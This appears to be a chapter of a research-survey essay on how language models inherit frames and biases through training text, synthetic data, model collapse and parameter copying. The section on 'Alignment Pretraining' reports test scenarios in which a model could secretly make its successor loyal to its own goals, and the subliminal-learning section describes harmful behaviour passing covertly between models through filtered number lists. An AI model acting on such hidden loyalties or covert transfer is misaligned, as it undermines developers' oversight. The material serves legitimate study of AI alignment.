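Word associations are only a small part of a frame. Frames also affect which parts of a story seem worth repeating. Psychologists study this with a version of the telephone game in which each person retells what the previous person wrote. In *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) gave the stories from five such experiments to the January 2023 version of ChatGPT. They asked it to shorten each story and then its own summaries, for three steps in total, and ran five chains per story.

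In its summaries, ChatGPT favoured the same kinds of content as people do. In a story about a woman flying to Australia, it kept more of the bad events, such as sitting near a man with a nasty cold, than of the good ones, such as a move to business class. The estimated difference was about 12 percentage points. When the story said that a man took an old woman's bag, the summaries more often described him as a thief than as a helper. ChatGPT also kept more of the gossip than of the facts about the weather, and more of the details that fitted gender stereotypes than of those that did not, though this difference was only about 6 points. The largest difference, about 52 points, was between warnings of danger and other statements about a product.

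People may have evolved to pay attention to threats and gossip, but a language model did not evolve. Acerbi and Stubbersfield suggest that ChatGPT acquired its preference for such stories from its training text, because people had already retold and preserved the ones that appealed to them. If so, ChatGPT fits Levine's description of a model that copies the results of human minds without sharing the process that formed them.

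Consistent with this explanation, ChatGPT favoured gender stereotypes from the first summary, whereas people in the human experiments at first kept more of the details that contradicted the stereotypes and favoured the stereotypes only later in the chain. In people, attention, memory and the wish to be understood can favour different details, but Acerbi and Stubbersfield think a model's preference can come only from its training. They did not test a base model, so the preference could have come from either stage of training.

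Later experiments used longer chains. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, had six models rephrase, continue or take inspiration from a text 50 times in a row. For properties such as length and toxicity (how rude or disrespectful a text is), they fitted a line relating the end of each chain to its beginning:

final value = I + s × initial value

If s is close to 1, a text that starts out ruder than another also ends up ruder by about as much. If s is close to 0, every chain ends near I, whatever its starting value. Perez and colleagues call this end point an attractor. They found that attractors were stronger for toxicity than for length, and stronger when the instructions gave the model more freedom. Further training could move an attractor or change its strength, so post-training can affect what a model tends to say as well as how well it follows instructions.

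Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, ran chains of 100 steps with a newer model, Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash. At each step they asked the model to pass on the important parts of a message to another AI agent. An invented news report about a library renovation shrank from 195 words to about 50, and only about 9 of its 26 marked details survived. The city's name survived in every chain. Quotations and expressions of doubt, including a councilman's warning that the budget was likely to increase, usually disappeared within a few steps.

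Gemini also moved texts towards a moderate level of confidence. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten versions of a passage about artificial sweeteners, from very tentative to absolutely certain. The versions initially differed by up to 4.8 points on a scale from 0 to 10, but by the end they differed by at most 0.6 and were all close to 4.4. Strong emotion faded as well, especially negative emotion about moral matters.

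This does not directly contradict the 2023 result, because a summary can keep an accident and leave out the anger about it. The studies also used different instructions and texts. But the newer model's retellings are less like human gossip and more like a business report. Post-training probably contributes a good deal to that style, though Ghafouri and Ferrara did not compare Gemini with its base model.

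Their experiment with a text about data privacy comes closest to showing a change of frame. The original described three perspectives people hold and said each involved trade-offs. After 100 retellings, fewer than one of the three perspectives remained on average, and only 59 percent of the texts still mentioned trade-offs. The model had often replaced "some observers suggest" with "pillars" or "key principles" and added numbered lists, which turned a disagreement between people into a scheme for analysing a problem. Across the experiments, human readers rated the retold texts as more credible and polished than the originals but remembered fewer facts from them.

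### Base model or later training

To find out which stage of training a bias comes from, researchers need to change one stage and keep the other fixed. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) did this for 32 cognitive biases, systematic errors of judgment such as Tversky and Kahneman's framing effect. They used two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, whose developers had post-trained them on different sets of example answers. They trained each base model on both sets, with three random seeds per combination to vary details such as the order of the examples.

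The researchers measured a bias by comparing the model's answers to two versions of a question. To test for anchoring, for instance, they asked what share of a budget to allocate, either directly or after asking whether the model intended to allocate more than 74 percent. The score was positive, up to 1, if the irrelevant number raised the answer, 0 if it had no effect, and negative if it lowered the answer.

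If each model's 32 scores are treated as coordinates, models with similar biases are close together. On average, models with the same base were 1.18 units apart and models with different bases were 1.33 apart, a difference of about 11 percent. Models trained on the same example answers were 1.24 apart and those trained on different answers were 1.28 apart, or about 4 percent. The biases therefore depended more on the base model than on the later training. The random seed had only a modest effect. The result was the same for Llama 2 and Mistral models that other developers had trained on OLMo's set of examples or on a third set.

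Itzhak and colleagues conclude that biases mainly originate in pretraining, but an 11 percent difference is not large. Grouping by base model scored only 0.10 on a standard measure of separation, where 0 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation. OLMo and T5 differ in size and design as well as training text, so the experiment shows that biases follow the base model, but not that they come from what people wrote.

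Post-training can still bring out a bias that the base model hardly shows. One test measured whether a model accepts a valid argument more readily when the conclusion is believable. T5 scored −0.03 before its original post-training and 0.50 afterwards, while OLMo went from 0.04 to −0.32. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the example answers, most versions of T5 still scored above zero and most versions of OLMo still scored below. They infer that the base models already had a hidden tendency in one direction or the other, which is plausible but hard to check directly.

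In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) studied opinions and found that post-training played a much larger role. They asked Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether a country should stop immigration, and saved copies of the models at intervals during training. GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. Its labels matched the researchers' own for 92 percent of the answers they checked.

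Training on example answers changed these opinions quickly. One Llama model became 38 percentage points more likely to give a neutral answer about immigration after training on WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Most of the change came in the first tenth of training. When the same base model was trained on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers written by a model, it hardly became more neutral but became 15 points more likely to give a supportive answer. These shifts matched the examples, as about 72 percent of the relevant ones in WildChat were neutral and 67 percent of those in Alpaca were supportive. Developers choose such collections to teach a model to follow instructions, so they may pass on opinions without intending to.

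Preference training, which uses pairs of answers that raters have compared, usually comes next. Bhatia and colleagues report that this changed opinions very little, because the two answers in a pair usually differed in style rather than in values. That somewhat understates the change, since one method raised the share of supportive answers about climate change by 27 points. When the researchers wrote new pairs with opposite opinions, a common method called DPO raised support on immigration by 53 points. Another method, PPO, still had almost no effect because it penalises the model for moving far from its starting point.

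The two studies are compatible if post-training easily changes the positions a model states but has less effect on how it reaches a judgment. An opinion on immigration appears in the example answers, so a model can copy it. Anchoring shows up only when two versions of a question are compared, and few example answers would teach a model to resist it. In 2025, Xuechunzi Bai and colleagues reported that explicitly unbiased models still form biased associations.

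But the distinction is not absolute. In De Bernardis's astronomy experiment, further training changed a model's stance less than the kind of explanation it used. The training text was old treatises that used the premodern frame throughout, whereas ordinary post-training examples cover many subjects and seldom share one way of reasoning. The effect of later training may depend mostly on what its examples have in common.

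### Whose frames a model inherits

The text developers collect does not represent all people equally. Much of it is in English, and people who write a lot online are not typical of humanity. Researchers can measure the effect on a model with the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about subjects such as religion, family and politics. In 2023, Mohammad Atari and colleagues compared GPT's answers with those of people around the world. Perez and colleagues summarise the finding as GPT's answers resembling those of people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies.

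*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes a more mixed pattern found by Tao and colleagues. GPT models consistently leaned towards self-expression values, such as tolerance and personal freedom, rather than concern with economic and physical security. They varied considerably on a second scale, from traditional to secular values. Asking a model to answer as a person from a particular country made its answers more accurate for some countries, but for others it did not help or made them worse.

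A model may also capture too little of how countries differ. In *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025), models asked to represent different countries gave similar answers for all of them, near the middle of almost every scale, while the real countries were much further apart. A model that always answers near the middle will seem accurate for any country whose people really are in the middle, so the study also measured how far a model's picture of each country departed from its global average. Using a country's own language usually helped.

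A model may therefore have a Western outlook when nobody specifies a culture, which resembles a person's own cultural frame. It may also fail to represent another culture when somebody does specify one, much as a person may have only a vague idea of foreigners.

Khan and colleagues doubt that a model's survey answers reveal an outlook. They asked five leading models of the time 180 questions from international opinion surveys, and changed only the order of the answer options or whether the model replied with a number or in words. These changes often shifted the answers by more than 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is the standard deviation between countries in the human data. Listing the options in reverse could therefore make a model appear to hold the views of a different culture.

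They also had the models rate which version of a job applicant's cover letter they preferred, after GPT-4o had rewritten the letters to express opposite values, such as individualism and collectivism. Asking for reasons before the rating changed the average preference between long-term and short-term thinking by 0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1. Telling the model to act as a career coach rather than a hiring manager also changed some of the preferences, although both should presumably recognise a good letter.

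Khan and colleagues also tested a claim by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. Mazeika's study made the model choose which of two groups to save. GPT-4o chose "no preference" every time Khan and colleagues offered it as an option, but again preferred some countries to others when they removed it.

GPT-4o could still have such a bias despite its neutral answers. A person who says on a questionnaire that all races are equal may still be slower to pair some names with pleasant words, which is why psychologists developed the Implicit Association Test. The forced choices might reveal a similar association, or they might be no more meaningful than guesses. Researchers could investigate this by checking whether the same preferences appear when the wording changes and whether they affect practical decisions.

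The comparison with people is also incomplete. Khan and colleagues compared changes in a model's answers with differences between national averages, but did not give people the same surveys in different formats. People's answers also depend on wording, as the framing effect shows. National averages vary less than individual answers because they combine many people's answers.

Khan and colleagues accept that their results do not make such tests fundamentally invalid, and that models may have stable preferences in narrower cases. Their evidence is strongest against conclusions based on a single format. A preference for self-expression would be much more convincing if it persisted across many formats, languages and everyday tasks. Even then, it would not amount to the outlook of any one society, because a model learns from many groups and may combine opinions that few people hold together. For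 example, Khan and colleagues cite a finding by Shibani Santurkar and colleagues that two early OpenAI models were typically liberal but expressed conservative views on religion.

### Text about AI and the behaviour of models

Models' training text also includes writing about AI, such as science fiction about machines that turn against people and technical papers on how AI systems might deceive their developers. A model that has learned to continue text that begins "You are an AI assistant" may use this writing to predict what an AI would do, and behave that way.

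Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens of text. The first model learned from ordinary web text. The second learned from the same text after the researchers removed most documents about AI, along with stories about evil machines, which together made up about 9 percent of the corpus. The other two learned from the ordinary text plus about 1 percent of synthetic documents, such as news articles, research papers and stories. One model's synthetic documents described AI systems that behaved badly in a difficult situation, and the other's described systems that behaved well.

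The researchers then gave each model 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the model's own. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503 came from a separate source, to test whether any effect carried over to new situations. The table shows how often each base model chose the harmful action.

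| Pretraining text | Situations like those in the added documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Text about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Text about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Documents about well-behaved AI had by far the largest effect, which extended to situations the documents did not cover. Documents about badly behaved AI raised harmful choices by only 6 points in situations they covered and not at all in others.

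A model that chose at random would pick the harmful action half the time, and so would one that always picked the first option, since the researchers presented each question in both orders. The ordinary model's 45 percent and the badly influenced model's 51 percent may therefore reflect the lack of a preference more than a tendency to seek power. Neither pattern can explain the scores of 9 and 6 percent, so the evidence that text can teach a model to act well is stronger than the evidence that frightening stories make it act badly. The 14-point fall after filtering still suggests that ordinary writing about AI has some harmful influence.

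Much of the benefit remained after post-training. Tice and colleagues trained all four models on the same conversations and preferences, then told them to be helpful, honest and harmless. The ordinary model now chose the harmful action 34 percent of the time, and the model that had read about well-behaved AI chose it 9 percent of the time. The gap was 25 points, down from 36 before post-training.

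The model that had read about badly behaved AI was worse than the ordinary model before post-training, but afterwards it chose the harmful action less often. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that has clearly learned what it looks like. If so, a model can inherit a concept of wrongdoing without the inclination to do wrong. Their examples of well-behaved AI may have worked partly for the same reason, since they often described an AI that considered the harmful action and explained why it rejected it.

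The researchers obtained a similar result by adding the documents only near the end of pretraining, with about a tenth as many synthetic tokens. After post-training, a model trained this way chose the harmful action 15.2 percent of the time, compared with 13.2 percent for one that had seen such documents from the start. The models with added good examples averaged 2 to 4 points lower on tests of general ability.

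Choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well during a long task, and these models were too weak for a realistic test on long tasks. Tice and colleagues also trained each version only once, and their post-training left out the reinforcement learning that leading developers now use. But unlike Itzhak and colleagues, they changed the pretraining text while keeping the model's design the same, so their results are more direct evidence that pretraining text can affect a model's behaviour.

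### Noticing and dropping an inherited bias

People rarely notice an inherited bias by examining their own thoughts. An employer in the résumé experiment saw only a few applications and could probably have given a reason for each decision. Researchers found the bias by comparing responses to thousands of résumés that differed only in the name.

Models are much easier to test for biases than people are. A researcher can ask a model the same question twice with one detail changed, without the first version affecting the second answer. Itzhak and colleagues used 30,000 test cases to measure 30 biases in models, far more cases than any person would answer. With both people and models, though, somebody else usually has to discover the bias.

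A person who hears about the result can remember it and distrust their first impression next time. A model normally keeps the same parameters until its developers retrain it, though they can put a warning in its instructions. Asking a model to explain itself may also change its answer, as it did with the cover letters, but won't necessarily make the answer less biased.

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues argue that people cannot entirely remove prejudice from a system that learns from human culture, and have to compensate for it instead. An employer can do this by hiding applicants' names, so that any associations the employer has with them don't affect the decision. This also works for a model that screens résumés, as long as nothing else in the text reveals what the name would have suggested.

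Developers can also try to change the model itself. Bhatia and colleagues found that preference training helps only if the paired answers differ in the relevant value, so somebody must already have identified the bias. Tice and colleagues had more success adding good examples than removing bad ones. Developers can even retrain a model from scratch on different text, which nobody can do with a person's childhood. They would still have to decide what to leave out, and text that links a name with unpleasant words may also contain accurate information about people with that name.

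## Learning from text that other models wrote

Tice and colleagues added synthetic documents about well-behaved AI to their training text. Developers now train on far larger amounts of text written by models. They also collect some unintentionally, because AI writes a growing share of the web. A model may therefore learn a frame from another model, which learned it from people or from yet another model.

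Each step in such a chain can change what is passed on. Psychologists have studied these changes in people since at least the 1930s, and some of their results also apply to machines. But models can inherit from each other in ways that people cannot, because two models can start with the same parameters.

### How much training text is machine-written

In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) examined 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies much of the text for training language models. They estimate that about 24 percent of pages in August 2026 contained text written or edited by AI, up from almost none before 2022. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. They corrected for AI detectors' mistakes by estimating error rates from older pages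 and from texts of known origin.

Other estimates range from 10 to 50 percent, largely because they count different pages. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, found significant signs of AI authorship on 10 percent of English-language pages in July 2026, but on more than a third of those published since ChatGPT's release. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, a study by the marketing firm Graphite, estimates that AI wrote 49.9 percent of new English articles in early 2026, almost the same share as a year earlier. As Search Engine Journal points out, Graphite counted only articles and lists, while Bestvater and colleagues also included forums, home pages and category pages.

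The difference between 10 and 24 percent is harder to explain. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with very little text and corrected for AI text that the detectors missed, and either choice may have raised their figure. Including other languages can't have caused the difference, because they found more AI text on English pages than on others.

These shares are only a rough guide to what a model learns from, because developers select their data and AI text is not spread evenly. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 27.5 percent of pages from the least connected sites, such as those of small businesses, but on 11.6 percent of pages from the most connected, such as the Internet Archive. In Bestvater and colleagues' samples from 2026, the share was about 10 percent for .com addresses and about 1 percent for .edu and .gov. A developer who favors university sites over commercial ones will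 therefore collect less AI text.

Many developers deliberately add far more model-written text. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by a team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a family of open models, four of which learned from the same 22 trillion tokens. About 10 trillion of those tokens, or 45 percent, were synthetic. The data company DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens for the model in the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), as part of a 20-trillion-token collection.

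Developers also reuse each other's collections. According to *Motif 3* (2026), about 70 percent of that model's 12.5 trillion training tokens came from Nemotron, the data that the chipmaker NVIDIA released for training its own models and others. Companies with closed models reveal less. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) confirms that Claude Opus 5 was trained partly on synthetic data, some of it written by the company's unreleased models, but does not give the amount.

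### Rewording human text and writing new text

A corpus that is 45 percent synthetic may still draw nearly all its facts from people. About 6.5 trillion of Trinity Large's synthetic tokens were reworded web text. DatologyAI selected good pages and had models rewrite them, for example as questions and answers or in the style of a lesson. NVIDIA similarly had a model pick out factual statements from Wikipedia articles and turn them into quiz questions (*Nemotron 3 Ultra*, 2026). Adding these questions late in the training of a smaller model raised its score on a test of factual knowledge from 40 to 50 percent. People had written down the facts, but the model apparently learned more of them when it also trained on them as questions.

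In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) had models of different sizes rewrite web pages as mathematical word problems, then trained new models on equal parts of rewritten and original text. A rewriter with 1 billion parameters produced better training text than one with 270 million, but larger rewriters, with up to 27 billion, did little or no better. Larger models know more, so a larger rewriter should have helped if the rewriters were adding much knowledge of their own. Most of the useful content therefore probably came from the original pages. The new models were small, though, and a stronger one might learn more from a better rewriter.

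Models can also write text that has no human original. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, compared reworded pages with "textbooks" that a 7-billion-parameter model wrote from short prompts about a topic. They trained more than a thousand models on different mixtures. When a third of the text was reworded and the rest was ordinary web text, models reached the same accuracy 5 to 10 times as fast as models trained only on web text. Reworded text on its own was no better than web text.

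Training on model-written textbooks alone gave notably worse results. A mixture with one third textbooks eventually did better than web text, but one with two thirds did not. This fits how the two kinds of text are made, since a model that rewords a page has the facts in front of it, while a model that writes a textbook must supply them from its parameters and may pass on its own gaps and errors.

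People seldom write down all their reasoning. A mathematician usually publishes the finished proof and leaves out the plans that failed. For this reason, *K2-Horizon* had models write out step-by-step reasoning for 250 million mathematics problems, along with texts that weigh alternatives or consider what would have happened otherwise. A model trained on these texts learns habits of thought from another model's writing, although that model presumably learned many of them from people.

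Values can pass between models in the same way. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* describes a set of multiple-choice questions about moral situations, based on existing collections of stories and social norms. NVIDIA had a Qwen model from Alibaba write the reasoning that leads to an answer, so the way of weighing the norms came from that model.

Even careful rewording can alter a frame. Ghafouri and Ferrara found that Gemini soon dropped quotations and expressions of doubt when it passed a message on. If developers reworded a corpus this way, a model trained on it would learn many of the same facts but might state them more confidently than the original writers did. Habits of style also spread. Bestvater and colleagues found that em dashes had become about twice as frequent on the web since 2023, and that sentences of the form "it's not just X, it's Y" had nearly tripled. Models learned both habits from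 people, use them more than people do, and now add them to the text that later models learn from.

### What happens in chains of people

In 1932, the psychologist Frederic Bartlett published experiments in which people retold a story in a chain, each working from the previous person's version. In the best known, English readers retold "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American story. The story became shorter and more conventional. Strange details disappeared or turned into familiar ones, as when canoes became boats. Bartlett concluded that people rebuild a story using the schemas they already have, rather than replaying a stored copy. He mostly described individual examples, so his work is better evidence of what kinds of change can occur than of how often they do.

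Chains can also create order that nobody planned. In 2008, Simon Kirby, Hannah Cornish and Kenny Smith taught people an "alien" language with a random name for each of 27 moving pictures, which combined three shapes, three colours and three kinds of movement. Each person studied about half the names, then named all 27 pictures, and those answers became the language taught to the next person. The participants did not know they were part of a chain, and most did not notice that the test included pictures they had never seen.

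After ten generations the languages were much easier to learn. In the first version of the experiment, this was partly because they had lost words. One language used the same word for every picture that moved horizontally. In the second version, the researchers removed duplicate names before passing a language on, so it could not become easier this way. Some languages then developed parts with their own meanings, such as a beginning for the colour and an ending for the movement. Someone who knew the parts could name a new picture correctly.

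The participants created this system without intending to. Names that fitted a pattern survived because the next person could work them out, while irregular names were lost unless that person had studied and remembered them. People therefore inherit a language shaped by the limits of earlier learners. The same may be true of other frames, since a set of ideas that is hard to learn from a few examples is less likely to reach the next generation intact.

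*Searching for Structure* (2024) repeated this kind of experiment with language models as the learners. The names again started as random strings, but they now described combinations of shape, colour and number. In one of the resulting languages, most words for the second shape began with "gi", and words for three objects ended in "pitite". The word "ginupitite" meant three objects of the second shape in any colour. Like some of the human languages, this one had gained structure but lost a distinction.

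### Why a chain drifts towards what its learners expect

In 2007 Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish worked out where a chain ends up if its learners follow the rules of probability. Each learner starts with a prior, which is how likely each hypothesis seems before any evidence, and combines it with what the previous person said to get a posterior, an updated probability for each hypothesis. They assumed that each learner picks a hypothesis at random according to the posterior, so a hypothesis with a posterior of 70 percent is picked 70 percent of the time.

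Take two hypotheses, A with a prior of 0.8 and B with a prior of 0.2. Each generation passes on a single message, "a" or "b", which matches the speaker's hypothesis 90 percent of the time. A learner then gives A these probabilities:

after hearing "a": (0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) ≈ 97.3 percent

after hearing "b": (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 30.8 percent

Suppose the first speaker believes B, the less favoured hypothesis. The next person hears "b" 90 percent of the time and "a" 10 percent of the time, so the chance that they adopt A is:

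0.9 × 0.308 + 0.1 × 0.973 ≈ 0.37

The same reasoning gives a rule for every later generation, where p is the chance that the current learner believes A:

next p = 0.374 + 0.532 × p

The chance rises to 57 percent after two generations, 77 percent after five and almost exactly 80 percent after ten, where it stays. In a chain that starts with A, it falls to the same 80 percent. By then the first speaker's belief no longer matters, and the chance matches the prior that every learner started with. Each message carries some information about the previous speaker, but messages are sometimes wrong, so information about the first speaker fades with every step.

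The same mild preference for A can have no effect or determine what everyone after the first speaker believes, depending on how people choose and how reliable the messages are. If people always adopt the more probable hypothesis, everyone in this example believes whatever they hear, and the chain ends up at A only half the time. If they follow the same rule but messages are right only 75 percent of the time, A is more probable even after hearing "b", so everyone after the first speaker adopts A.

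Kalish, Griffiths and Stephan Lewandowsky found a similar drift in people. Participants learned how the length of one bar depended on the length of another, and each person's answers became the next person's examples. Most chains ended with the rule that the two lengths increase together, even when the first person had learned the opposite or seen random pairs. Researchers can therefore use chains to find out what learners expect.

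When each learner learns from the one before, the chain settles on what the learners already expect only if nothing outside it corrects them. The students in Lille who improved a wheel, for example, could test each design on a track. A person who retells a story cannot check it against the events, and neither can a model that rewords another model's text.

### Chains of models

The attractors that Perez and colleagues found in chains of language models play a role similar to the learners' prior. The researchers did not assume that a model has a prior in the same sense as a person, so they estimated the attractors directly from how texts changed. Their equation has the same form as the rule above, although each step in it covers a whole chain of 50 retellings:

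attractor = I / (1 − s)

With the numbers from the two-hypothesis example, this gives 0.374 / (1 − 0.532) ≈ 0.8, which matches the prior. For texts, the attractor might be a particular length or level of difficulty. The researchers estimated attractors from only the first 10 retellings, and these seemed to agree well with the results after 50.

GPT-3.5 and the smaller Llama 3 model tended to shorten texts, while GPT-4o-mini and Mistral's Mixtral model lengthened them. Another Mistral model's texts were less toxic than the smaller Llama model's after one step of one task, but after nine steps the Llama model's were much less toxic. Testing one answer can therefore give the wrong idea of how a model will change a text over many steps.

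In two base models, post-training lowered the attractor for length and raised the one for difficulty, but did not clearly move those for toxicity and positive tone. The base models had apparently acquired those last two from their training text, perhaps because developers had already filtered it. What a chain of models converges on is therefore partly inherited from human writing and partly the result of developers' choices in post-training.

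### Model collapse

The models in these chains had fixed parameters, so only the text changed. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues studied what happens when developers train each new model on text from the previous one. They started with a small model that had learned from Wikipedia articles and repeated the cycle several times. One late-generation model responded to a prompt about medieval architecture by listing jackrabbits with tails of different colours. They called this decline over generations model collapse.

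A simpler case shows the mechanism. Suppose the original data follow a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a variance of 1. The first model draws 100 numbers from this curve, and the next model fits a new curve to them by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the curve that makes those numbers most probable. The fitted curve is on average slightly too narrow, because it measures the spread around the sample's own mean, which is always at least as close to the numbers as the true mean is. With 100 numbers, the expected variance falls by 1 percent:

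expected variance after one generation = 1 − 1/100 = 0.99

expected variance after 100 generations = 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

A few chains that happen to stay wide raise this average. In a typical chain, the variance falls to about 0.13. The centre of the curve also drifts, by a root-mean-square distance of about 0.8 original standard deviations, so after 100 generations the model is too narrow and often centred in the wrong place.

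Rare cases disappear first. If one page in a thousand mentions a certain custom, 100 randomly chosen pages have about a 90 percent chance of not mentioning it (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90). A model that learns only from pages that don't mention the custom cannot learn of it or pass it on. The Polar Inuit lost their kayaks in much the same way. *Context Collapse* (2026) calls the loss of rare cases early collapse, and the later state, in which a model produces little variety of any kind, late collapse.

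Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in 2024 that developers do not throw away the old data each time. They compared replacing the data in every generation with adding each new batch to everything collected before. For a simple statistical model, fitting a straight-line relationship to noisy data, they calculated how the error grows over n generations, relative to a model trained on the original data:

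replacing the data: error grows in proportion to n

keeping all the data: error ≤ 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n² < π²/6 ≈ 1.64

After 100 generations, the error is 100 times its original size if new data replace the old, but at most about 1.63 times if the old data are kept. Keeping the old data limits the error because each new batch is a smaller share of the total. In the tenth generation, the newest batch is only a tenth of the data, so its mistakes have little effect. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same contrast in small language models trained on children's stories and in models that generate images and molecules.

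### Where the dispute stands

Researchers now largely agree that models collapse when they learn only from synthetic data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) considers this inevitable, and reports that several studies found that accumulating real data remedies it. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) says that keeping even 1 percent real data changes the outcome qualitatively. But *Context Collapse* cites a proof by Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues that as little as 0.1 percent synthetic data can stop a model from improving further.

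These results conflict less than they appear to, because researchers define "collapse" differently. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) notes this and counts a model as collapsed if its error is much larger than it would be with the same amount of natural data. By that standard, Gerstgrasser's accumulating models do collapse. After 100 generations they have 100 times as much data as at the start. If people had written all of it, the error would have fallen to about a hundredth of what it was, but it stays near its original level. Keeping old text prevents a large rise in error, but it does not make machine text a full substitute for new human text.

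Theories of collapse also assume that a model's output goes into the next corpus more or less at random, but developers choose what to generate and usually filter it. Kang and colleagues found no decline from reworded text in a single round of training, though mixtures with textbooks showed some of the patterns the theories predict. Their study doesn't show what would happen after ten rounds, and its largest models had only 3 billion parameters.

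Models trained on a lot of synthetic text are useful. *K2-Horizon*'s largest model is competitive with other strong open models. Partway through training, it led several of them in mathematics but trailed slightly on general knowledge. A loss of rare facts could produce this pattern, but so could the model's smaller size or its developers' emphasis on reasoning. Most benchmarks would not reveal the loss of an obscure custom, so good scores are better evidence against late collapse than against early collapse.

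Early collapse matters more for the inheritance of frames. Many minority views and local practices appear in only a few documents, so a model that rewrites the web may leave them out long before its English gets worse. Developers can guard against this by keeping the original pages, as long as people continue to write new ones.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can also pass on a trait through text that seems to have nothing to do with it. They told a GPT-4.1 nano model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any answer that contained more than numbers, then trained a second copy of the original model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the original model named the owl about 12 percent of the time, and the trained copy did so more than 60 percent of the time. They called this subliminal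 learning.

The researchers found a similar result with harmful behaviour. A teacher model that had learned to give malicious advice wrote lists of numbers, and they filtered out numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Students trained on the remaining numbers gave harmful answers to about 10 percent of ordinary questions, while students of a normal teacher almost never did.

The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different starting models. It also did not occur when a model read the numbers in its prompt instead of training on them. If the numbers contained a hidden message about owls, other models should have been able to learn it too. Passing on the trait seems to depend on how one particular set of parameters produces numbers.

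A model with only two parameters, a and b, shows how this could work. Suppose its output for a number prompt is 2a + b. Training the teacher to like owls raises a by 0.1 and b by 0.3, which also raises the number output by 0.5. A student that starts with the teacher's original parameters is then trained to match that output. Training changes each parameter in proportion to its effect on the output, so a rises by 0.2 and b by 0.1. If b also affects which animal the model prefers, training on numbers has moved the student towards owls.

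Multiplying the teacher's and student's changes for each parameter and adding the results gives a measure of how far they agree:

0.1 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.05

Cloud and colleagues proved that this sum cannot be negative for a sufficiently small training step if both models start with the same parameters. Such a step therefore never moves the student away from the teacher overall, whatever the training data is about. Individual parameters can still move away, so the proof does not guarantee that any particular trait will pass to the student. The proof also assumes that the teacher's parameters have changed, whereas the owl-loving teacher had only received an instruction.

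*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a common method of further training that adjusts a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. The paper focuses on open models because OpenAI does not disclose how it does this training for customers. LoRA would not explain another of Cloud's experiments, which used a small network that recognises handwritten digits. A student network trained on pictures of random noise to match some of its teacher's outputs that had no connection with digits. It could then recognise more than half of real digits, if it had started with the same parameters as the teacher. The basic mechanism is therefore real, but it is unclear how much it matters when language models are trained in the usual way.

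The risk is limited because both models must start from the same parameters. Text from Alibaba's models probably would not affect NVIDIA's in this way, though visible opinions and habits could still pass between them. Even when a company trains a new model on an older one's writing, the new model usually starts with fresh random parameters. The risk is greater when developers make several versions of one base model and train one version on another's output.

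People sometimes pick up unstated attitudes, but they do so from tone, gestures or choice of words, which any attentive observer could notice. Subliminal learning would require two people whose brains had the same connections, each doing the same job. Even identical twins do not have such brains. Their shared genome contains about 6 billion bits, while the cortex may be able to hold about 10 trillion, so genes cannot specify each connection separately. Each twin's brain also develops through its own experience.

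### Copying the parameters

Developers can also skip teaching and copy a model's parameters. The largest *K2-Horizon* model is a 758-gigabyte file that anybody may download. The copy immediately has every fact, frame and bias of the original, along with the passages it memorised. People can't copy knowledge this way and have to learn even their parents' language from the beginning.

Copying therefore avoids the pressure that shaped Kirby's languages, in which a word survived only if the next person could learn or guess it. A copied file preserves everything exactly, including mistakes and random strings that no learner could reconstruct from a few examples. When thousands of people learn from one teacher, they misunderstand different things, and some of their variations may be improvements, as with the Greenland kayak. Identical copies of a model vary only if developers train them further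 or users give them different information.

Developers can also combine what separate copies of a model have learned. The *K2-Horizon* team copied a partly trained model and trained each copy in one of five fields, including web search, scientific reasoning and the use of software tools. They then merged the parameters of the five specialists into one model. Merging took a few minutes and kept most of what each specialist had gained, whereas five human experts would need years to teach one another their fields.

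## Knowledge gained by trial, reward and discovery

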